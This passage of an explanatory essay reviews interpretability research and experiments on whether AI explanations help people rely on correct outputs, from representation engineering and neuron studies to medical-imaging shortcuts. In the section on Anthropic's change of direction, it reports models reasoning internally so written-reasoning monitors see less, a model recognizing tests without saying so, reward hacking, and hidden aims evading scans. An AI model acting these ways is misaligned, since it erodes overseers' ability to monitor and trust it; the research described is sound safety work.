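Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt the bottom-up programme itself. They argue that a language model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour comes from an enormous number of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't track every molecule to forecast rain, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

They also point out that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. If so short a description captured the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. A summary also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

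Finally, they point to the field's record. Saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values, so the maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence, but on another dataset it responded to different types. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that seemed responsible for one task, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

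*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this criticism. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict social emotions, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and to test it against specific alternatives.

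Hendrycks and Hiscott propose starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Researchers look for the pattern that goes with honesty, for example, and then strengthen it. Hendrycks and Hiscott say they have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack, so they have a stake in the approach's success. Representation engineering also needs the same checks as the methods they criticise, since it relies on reading patterns in activations much as a probe does.

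Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from size counts against finding a short explanation of everything a model does, but researchers often need much less. The one-line asthma rule, for example, was enough to keep a network out of a clinical trial. Hendrycks and Hiscott also described the returns from interpretability as roughly nonexistent, which is too harsh given the Sonnet 4.5 study published later in 2025. However, the steering vector in that study was a pattern across many neurons, so its success supports the approach they recommend over analysing a model piece by piece.

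A newer reply, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that individual neurons do make sense. The best-known example of a confusing neuron, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In InceptionV1, the image network that the early field studied most, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret after ordinary changes to the network's design, with the same size and training data.

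Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately in the language model Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In a 2023 OpenAI project, Cammarata and others found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the language model they studied. Some neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs may have acquired them step by step. One learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

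If Cammarata is right, researchers can study neurons directly and don't need sparse autoencoders to untangle them. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are also sparse and predictable.

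testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but points out that nobody knows whether it applies to leading companies' models with unpublished designs. The post also recalls that the field began partly in order to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that predicts what a neuron does on ordinary text may fail in exactly those situations, as the BERT example shows. Clear neurons would not answer the argument from size either, because an explanation with a million clear parts is still too long for anyone to follow.

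### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. For years it mainly worked on breaking models down into understandable components and describing how these interact. In a 3 December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has focused more on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues basic research on how models think and how they apply what they learned in training to new situations.

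Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that safety work needs interpretability now. Developers have to find out why a model misbehaved in a particular incident, and the answer often depends on what it was "thinking" at the time. They also need to predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour.

Another reason is that black-box monitoring may be getting weaker. Developers can watch for problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, but this reveals less if the model does more of its reasoning internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants better white-box monitoring, which also examines a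 model's activations.

One white-box method translates a model's activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one to describe a set of activations in words and the other to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so a useful description has to contain information about the original activations.

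Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes thought a situation was a test without saying so. With Sonnet 4.5, the researchers already suspected that the model recognized tests and built a vector for that recognition, whereas this method can reveal it even when nobody is looking for it.

As with other post hoc explanations, a plausible description may be unfaithful. Training rewards accurate rebuilding of the activations, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. A description could include an invented thought if this did not make the rebuilding less accurate. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that nobody can trace a given statement to the part of the activations that led to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore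 confirmed their findings with other methods, and investigators should probably treat such descriptions as leads to follow up.

Probes are also used to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Goodfire reports finding a clear internal signal that accompanies this behavior and has built probes that detect it as the model works.

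According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors models in use with tools that translate activations into text, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They fall well short of the scan that Amodei hoped would find most problems by 2027.

Unreliable tools can still provide good evidence that something is wrong. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". To see why, suppose (with invented numbers) that there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that a tool raises a false alarm for 5% of models without one.

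| | Tool that finds 30% of hidden aims | Tool that finds 95% of hidden aims |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hidden aim after an alarm | 40% | 68% |
| Chance of a hidden aim after no alarm | 7.6% | 0.6% |

An alarm from the weaker tool raises the chance from 10% to 40%, which is easily enough to justify an investigation. But if the tool finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.6%. A developer who wants to release a model because a scan found nothing needs something like the stronger tool, and needs to know how often it misses. The miss rate is hard to measure because nobody has a collection of models with naturally occurring hidden aims to test the tool on.

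A weak monitor can also add to other safeguards. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses 20% of harmful plans, and a white-box monitor misses 50%. If they miss plans independently, only 10% get past both. The benefit is smaller if they tend to miss the same plans, but they may often make different mistakes because they read different things. If models wrote down less of their reasoning and the first monitor missed 60%, 30% would get past both. The white-box monitor would then have to miss only about 17%, instead of 50%, to bring the combined figure back to 10%.

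## Whether explanations help people rely on the right outputs

Doctors, judges and loan officers often make the final decision and treat a model's output as advice. Many people who favour explanations expect that someone who sees the reasons for an output will follow it more often when it is right and override it more often when it is wrong. Many people who prefer testing doubt this. Some of the hundreds of experiments on people who work with AI compare the same advice with and without an explanation.

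The results are easy to misread because an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by making them agree with the model more. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and people follow it 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong. They get 64 cases right by following the model and 4 by overriding it, for a total of 68. If an explanation persuades them to follow the model 90% of the time, they get 72 + 2 = 74 right. They are more accurate but catch half as many of the model's errors, and they would have got 80 right by following it every time. If the model were right on only 50 cases, the same increase in agreement would not change their accuracy.

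An experiment is more informative if it reports separately what people do when the model is right and when it is wrong, and also reports whether people and the model together do better than either alone.

### Pooled results

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, such as chatbots. On average, people did better with the AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how much results typically vary). But in the experiments that also tested the AI on its own, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

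People gained more from the AI when it gave explanations, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). The team's earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), had found that explanations made no significant difference. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of them on older kinds of AI.

The newer result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing people who had AI help with people who had none. People with help could do better by deferring more to a strong AI, as in the example of the 100 cases. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in their tasks or participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments.

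In the 2024 analysis, whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more than whether the AI gave explanations. When people were better, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. In classifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. One possible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

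Another possibility is that most experiments give people no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included versions in which participants were told the right answers.

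| | Results pooled | People and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, and participants learned the right answers | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations, and participants did not learn the right answers | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

This would make sense if people have to learn from experience how to tell good explanations from bad ones. But the result in the top row is uncertain, and no study randomly varied whether participants learned the answers, so some other difference between the studies could be responsible. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary this directly.

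### Seeing how a simple model works

Readable models provide a useful test because people see the calculation itself, so an unfaithful explanation can't be the cause of a bad result. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people recruited online used a model to help them estimate the prices of flats, mostly in New York.

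Within each experiment, everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, but only some people also saw the model's formula, which added a fixed amount for each feature of the flat, such as $350,000 per bathroom. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were given the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

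The study also included a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The model valued it far too highly, because it added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms even though the flat had only one bedroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

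weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as people who did not.

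The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, so in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned some participants that the flat was unusual. The warning led to better corrections, and among people who saw it, the formula no longer made a significant difference.

The harm therefore seems avoidable, for instance by asking people for their own estimate first. A bigger concern for a hospital or lender considering a readable model is that none of the four experiments found that seeing how the model worked helped people correct it.

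### Highlighted words and written arguments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier experiments had mostly used an AI that was much better than the participants. In one of these, people recognised deceptive reviews 51% of the time working alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help and explanations, while the AI alone recognised them 87% of the time. The help made people more accurate, but using the AI without them would have been more accurate still.

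Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

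On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. Participants found out after each case whether they had been right, so the lack of feedback that Berger and colleagues describe can't account for this result.

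On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answers tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on that task and may have learned to rely on it less.

Another version of the explanations gave the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the answers the AI was unsure of, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. To benefit, they had to doubt the AI and then solve the problem themselves.

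### Clinicians with a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model that has learned something wrong. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

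The clinicians diagnosed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations, which were heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

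Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this as follows.

| Model | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps for the biased models marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In an example the university published, the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae stand out. A clinician who thought about this might have asked why a model was using bones to diagnose pneumonia. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

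The study does not settle whether heat maps help. The explanations reduced the damage from the biased models by an estimated 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have slightly increased the damage or prevented more than half of it. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would still do worse than they would have without the biased model.

Two smaller medical experiments also suggest that most of the benefit comes from the AI's advice rather than the explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% when they also had saliency maps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

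In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants identified far more infections with the AI than with a standard clinical rule. One of the three groups saw only figures on how well the AI performed, while the other two saw explanations. All three groups detected between 60% and 62% of the infections, so the explanations seem to have added little to detection, although the paper's title implies that they helped.

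### Explanations in ordinary language

Language models can explain an output in complete sentences, which may be easier to use than a formula or a heat map. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the clearest benefit. In its experiment, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no measurable fall in how often they overrode wrong advice. The overall share of appropriate decisions rose by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for different kinds of data. Only the second increase was clearly significant on its own.

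This result is better than what Bansal and colleagues found, because people did better when the advice was correct and not detectably worse when it was wrong. However, according to the paper, this doesn't show that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice. People didn't catch more mistakes, and the experiment could have missed a small increase in the number they accepted.

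In other experiments, the effect depended on the task or the user. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies. On one task, people who had explanations from a language model usually followed correct predictions but recovered from wrong ones less often than the other groups, although the differences between groups were not significant. On another task, people with explanations did best at both.

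In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made their own choice and then saw the AI's suggestion. Among those with no experience of AI, written explanations seemed the most persuasive kind, whether or not the AI was right. People with experience were harder to persuade, including when they were wrong and the AI was right. In those cases, they changed their answer 47% of the time, compared with 51% for people without experience.

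### When an explanation lets people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that these results are mixed because an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and most explanations don't make that possible.

The main example is a maze, where a user has to decide whether an AI is right that there is a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its route, the user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less time than solving the maze. The user can then catch the AI's mistakes even if the AI is less accurate than people are on average. Similarly, a user can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, which is faster than finding them.

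Even in a maze, a valid route proves that there is an exit, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none. A single valid route is also little help to a user who wants to know which of three exits is closest. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would work, because the user could compare them.

The form of an explanation matters less than whether the user can check the output with it. If an AI gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that confirms it, reading that sentence is enough to verify the answer. But if an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the user still has to read the rest of the review, which may be scathing.

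Fok and Weld compare 29 results from earlier research:

| | Number of results | Did people and AI together beat both alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allows verification | 5 | Yes, in all 5 |
| Explanation does not allow verification | 21 | No |
| Explanation does not allow verification | 3 | Yes, but they also did so without the explanation |

Fok and Weld's grouping fits the results perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because they decided which explanations allow verification when the results were already available. Some of these decisions were difficult. For example, they decided that written reasons for answers to multiple-choice questions about long documents don't allow verification, but that a version in which the user could question the AI does. The evidence would be more convincing if people who didn't know the results had sorted the explanations.

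Newer experiments can test the theory because they came after it. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made claims about a dataset and supported some of them with citations that showed users the steps of the analysis and their results. As supporters of explanation hope, citations made people rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate than they did with no explanation.

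Some users saw the computer code behind a claim instead. They could in principle have used it to check the claim, but citations were better at making people doubt incorrect claims, presumably because the steps were easier to read than code. This fits Fok and Weld's view that the effort of checking matters. However, the experiments measured how accurate people thought the claims were, and people might act differently when they have a decision to make.

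*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the AI's explanations more in their decisions reported relying on the AI more, while people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. These are only correlations, and the first was small (r = 0.26). People who already distrust an AI may be more inclined to look at the evidence.

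The account also fits the flat-price and heat-map examples. Someone who knows that a formula adds $350,000 per bathroom still doesn't know what a particular flat sold for. A heat map that highlights the bones gives a clinician reason to distrust the model, but the clinician still has to diagnose the patient.

A bad reason can also accompany a correct answer. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the ones people made when the explanation highlighted facts relevant to the task. The participants may have been right to object to the use of gender, but their objection did not help them identify wrong answers.

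Fok and Weld's account leaves out one way that explanations can help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies, on detecting deceptive text and on judging whether a text is positive. It estimates that explanations could make people roughly 10% to 15% more accurate than they are with the AI's prediction alone, mostly by helping them use information already in the text. For example, an AI might highlight a telling phrase that someone had missed, which could improve their judgement even though it wouldn't prove the answer. Such gains would be consistent with the small benefits in some of the language-model experiments.

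### Whether the explanations are faithful

Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. This is true of the maze, where a valid route proves there is a way out, however the AI found its answer. But when people can't verify an answer, they may use an explanation to judge whether the model's reasons were good. They can do that only if the explanation describes the reasons the model actually used.

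Saliency maps don't always help people rely on the right outputs. In one of the two tests described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), some maps barely changed when researchers randomised part of a network, an example Hendrycks and Hiscott also use.

In one test, the researchers replace a trained image network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned. After each step, they make a new saliency map and measure how similar it is to the original. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal.

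The other test trains a new network on images with shuffled labels, so a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The network can memorise these labels but can't learn what a 3 looks like. If its maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be showing why that second network recognises a 3.

Some methods passed, including a simple one that measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did badly because their maps stayed much the same after the researchers randomised the network's upper layers. These maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which an ordinary edge detector can do without access to the network. A method that passes may still mislead in other ways, since the tests show only that its maps depend on the network.

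*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) concerns methods that divide the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. Two widely used ones, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have a property called completeness. The credits add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the prediction for some baseline case:

sum of credits = f(x) − f(baseline)

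This can hide what people want to know, even though it sounds like a guarantee of accuracy. For example, two hypothetical models might use only the dose of a drug to predict a patient's chance of recovery.

| Dose | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mg (baseline) | 40% | 40% |
| 20 mg | 50% | 60% |
| 30 mg | 55% | 70% |
| 40 mg (this patient) | 60% | 60% |
| 50 mg | 65% | 50% |

The dose is the only input, so a complete method must credit it with the full 60 − 40 = 20 points in both models. A doctor who sees "dose: +20" for either model may assume that it would predict a better result with a higher dose, which is true of model A but false of model B.

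Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if its credits for the sum of two models are the sums of its credits for each model. If the model could be any member of a sufficiently varied family, such as neural networks, the credits from these methods may be no better than a coin toss for predicting whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output.

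The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. If the doctor knew that the model's predictions either rose steadily or fell steadily with the dose, "+20" would be enough to tell which. But people usually ask for an explanation of a black box because they don't know such things about it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. The doctor could enter a dose of 50 mg and see whether the model predicts 65% or 50%.

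### Poor explanations, lay users and artificial tasks

Neither faithfulness nor clear presentation seems to be enough to make an explanation improve people's decisions. The formula for the flats was perfectly faithful, and people still didn't correct its mistakes any better. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the AI's highlights with ones a person had chosen, accuracy on the reviews did not significantly improve. Supporters of explanation can reply that these experiments used poor explanations. The tests of saliency maps support them, because nobody should expect an unfaithful map to improve decisions, and the experiments with citations suggest that better explanations may be possible.

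Another reply is that most participants were members of the public recruited online. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that such participants benefit less from AI than others do, but that finding concerns AI help in general. The studies of hospital clinicians and neurosurgeons also found no significant extra benefit from explanations. Both used heat maps or similar images, so experts might do better with another kind of explanation.

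The objection that the tasks are artificial is stronger. A participant who sees a model for 20 minutes has little time to learn when it tends to be wrong, whereas a radiologist might use one for years and find out what happened to many of the patients. Participants also have less at stake than a doctor with a real patient, so they may not read the explanations carefully. The same may be true of a clinician who reads six invented or anonymous cases in a survey. But longer use could also lead people to accept more wrong outputs, if they stop checking a model that is usually right.

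These experiments also test only whether explanations help users with individual decisions. Even an explanation that never did so could help a developer find cases a model would get wrong before anyone relied on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, used their model's visible formula to work out which flats it would get wrong.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A convincing trial would follow professionals for several months as they used a model about as accurate as they are. Researchers would randomly assign them to three groups. One would see the model's answers and its confidence, another would also see real explanations, and the third would see similar-looking explanations taken from other cases. The third group is necessary because, as Fok and Weld note, explanations can raise trust regardless of their quality. Half of each group would regularly learn the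 right answers, which would test the suggestion by Berger and colleagues.

The researchers would have to include known model mistakes, some caused by a shortcut like the one in the biased pneumonia models. For safety, they could use past cases mixed in with the professionals' ordinary work. They should also choose cases that a careful person could answer correctly from the information given. If two loan applicants have identical records and only one repays, as in an example from Fok and Weld, no explanation could help a loan officer decide which one to refuse.

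Supporters of explanation would be right about this use if people shown real explanations overrode more of the model's mistakes than people shown confidence scores or mismatched explanations, without also overriding more of its correct answers. If all three groups did equally well in a trial large enough to rule out a useful difference, the critics would be right. The clinician study was too small to rule one out. Its margin of error was about 5 points, and reducing that to 2 points with the same design would take about six times as many clinicians, or roughly 2,800.

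The trial could also test Fok and Weld's account if it used several tasks. Beforehand, independent judges would rate how easy each explanation made it for a user to check the answer. If the account is right, explanations would help most on the tasks with the highest ratings and make little difference on the others.

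## Whether testing finds the faults that an explanation would reveal

Explanations might help the developers and auditors who decide whether anyone should use a model at all, even if they seldom help a doctor judge a single prediction. They would be most useful if they revealed faults that tests miss. The asthma rule is the best-known example of such a fault found by reading a model, but other checks might have found it too.

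### Other ways to catch the asthma fault

The pneumonia team's test set could not reveal the fault, because the asthmatics in it had also received prompt, intensive care. External validation would probably have missed it too. The records already came from 78 hospitals, and if doctors elsewhere took asthma just as seriously, a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would have scored well on their patients.

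The most direct test would have been to follow asthmatics who stayed at home with pneumonia. If hospitals admitted nearly all asthmatics with pneumonia, there would have been few to follow. Caruana and colleagues also point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to collect better data.

The team could instead have tested the neural network by changing one finding at a time. For example, they could have switched a test patient's asthma from "no" to "yes" and seen whether the predicted risk rose or fell. Doing this for 46 findings and 4,352 patients takes about 200,000 runs, which is little work for a computer. The results would show which findings raise or lower the predicted risk. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered it would have had the same reason to object as one who read the rule.

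This check doesn't require access to the network's weights, but an expert has to look at the results. An accuracy score calculated from the same patients would not have raised the question.

The list might have revealed more than the rules. The rule learner produced no rule about chest pain, and the researchers noticed the chest-pain pattern only when they built a newer readable model two decades later. Caruana believes the network had learned it too. Someone who reads one model can therefore miss faults in another, even if both learned from the same data.

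Changing one finding at a time would miss a fault that depends on two findings together. There are 1,035 possible pairs, more than a doctor would study carefully. The newer readable model does better here because its training procedure ranks the pairs and keeps only the ten most useful.

Reading that model also exposed a problem in the data. The model's graph for heart rate had a strange shape, which led Caruana and colleagues to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database apparently stored every normal rate as zero. A simple chart of the recorded rates would have shown this too, but the researchers checked the rates only after seeing the model's graph.

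### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found one in a neural network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. The network's AUC (a measure of how well it ranks X-rays with pneumonia above those without) was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's network.

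About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH, so a network could score well just by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, regardless of what they show, gives an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two places.

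To test whether this shortcut was responsible, they assembled new sets of 20,000 patients. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia the same in every set but varied how unevenly the cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
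| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and seemed to do worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The Indiana figures are uncertain, though, because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia.

New data exposed this fault, but analyzing the old data differently could have exposed it too. When Zech and colleagues scored the original network on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The AUC of 0.931 was so high because it included comparisons between patients from different hospitals.

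Heat maps partly explained the cause by showing that the network trained to identify hospitals responded to a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. But most other parts of the X-ray also revealed the hospital. On average, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify an X-ray as coming from the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Someone who saw only the heat maps might have cropped out the markers and wrongly considered the problem solved.

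A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The researchers learned why the network could tell the X-rays apart only by looking at the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital had stored one department's images with the colours inverted.

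### COVID-19 models and shortcuts that travel

Early in the pandemic, several teams announced neural networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while all the negative ones came from an NIH collection of more than 112,000. A network could therefore classify every X-ray correctly by using any consistent difference between the two sources.

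The networks did well on held-out X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did worse on X-rays from the other sources, even though their positive and negative training images came from the same region.

New data again exposed the fault, and this time explanations helped more in finding the causes. Saliency maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that show left and right. DeGrave and colleagues then checked the markers without looking inside the network, by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap raised the negative X-ray's predicted odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold and cut the positive X-ray's odds to about 1/280 of their original value. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect.

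DeGrave and colleagues' best argument for explanations concerns shortcuts that also work in new hospitals. The saliency maps suggested that the networks used the position of the patient's shoulders, which also differed between positive and negative X-rays in the Spanish data. A network that relied on this difference would benefit from it in both places, so an external test would overstate how good the network was. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals. However, they also revealed the difference in position by averaging all the X-rays from each source into one picture, which requires no model.

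Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead. It could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The asthma fault is of the same kind. External validation finds shortcuts that differ between hospitals, but not those that come from how doctors everywhere treat patients.

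Later COVID-19 studies found similar drops in performance. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) reports high accuracy on X-rays from sources the networks were trained on and poor accuracy on X-rays from other sources. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients, even though they came from the same institution.

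Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one irrelevant property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a model can separate infected patients from healthy ones, that property is a possible shortcut. This method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that checks large collections and flags images for people to review. Checks like these can find a shortcut without anyone explaining a model, but only if someone has already thought of the property to check.

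### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

Caruana and colleagues' readable model predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients whose blood urea doctors hadn't measured, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. The model was learning from the doctors' judgement as well as the patients' condition.

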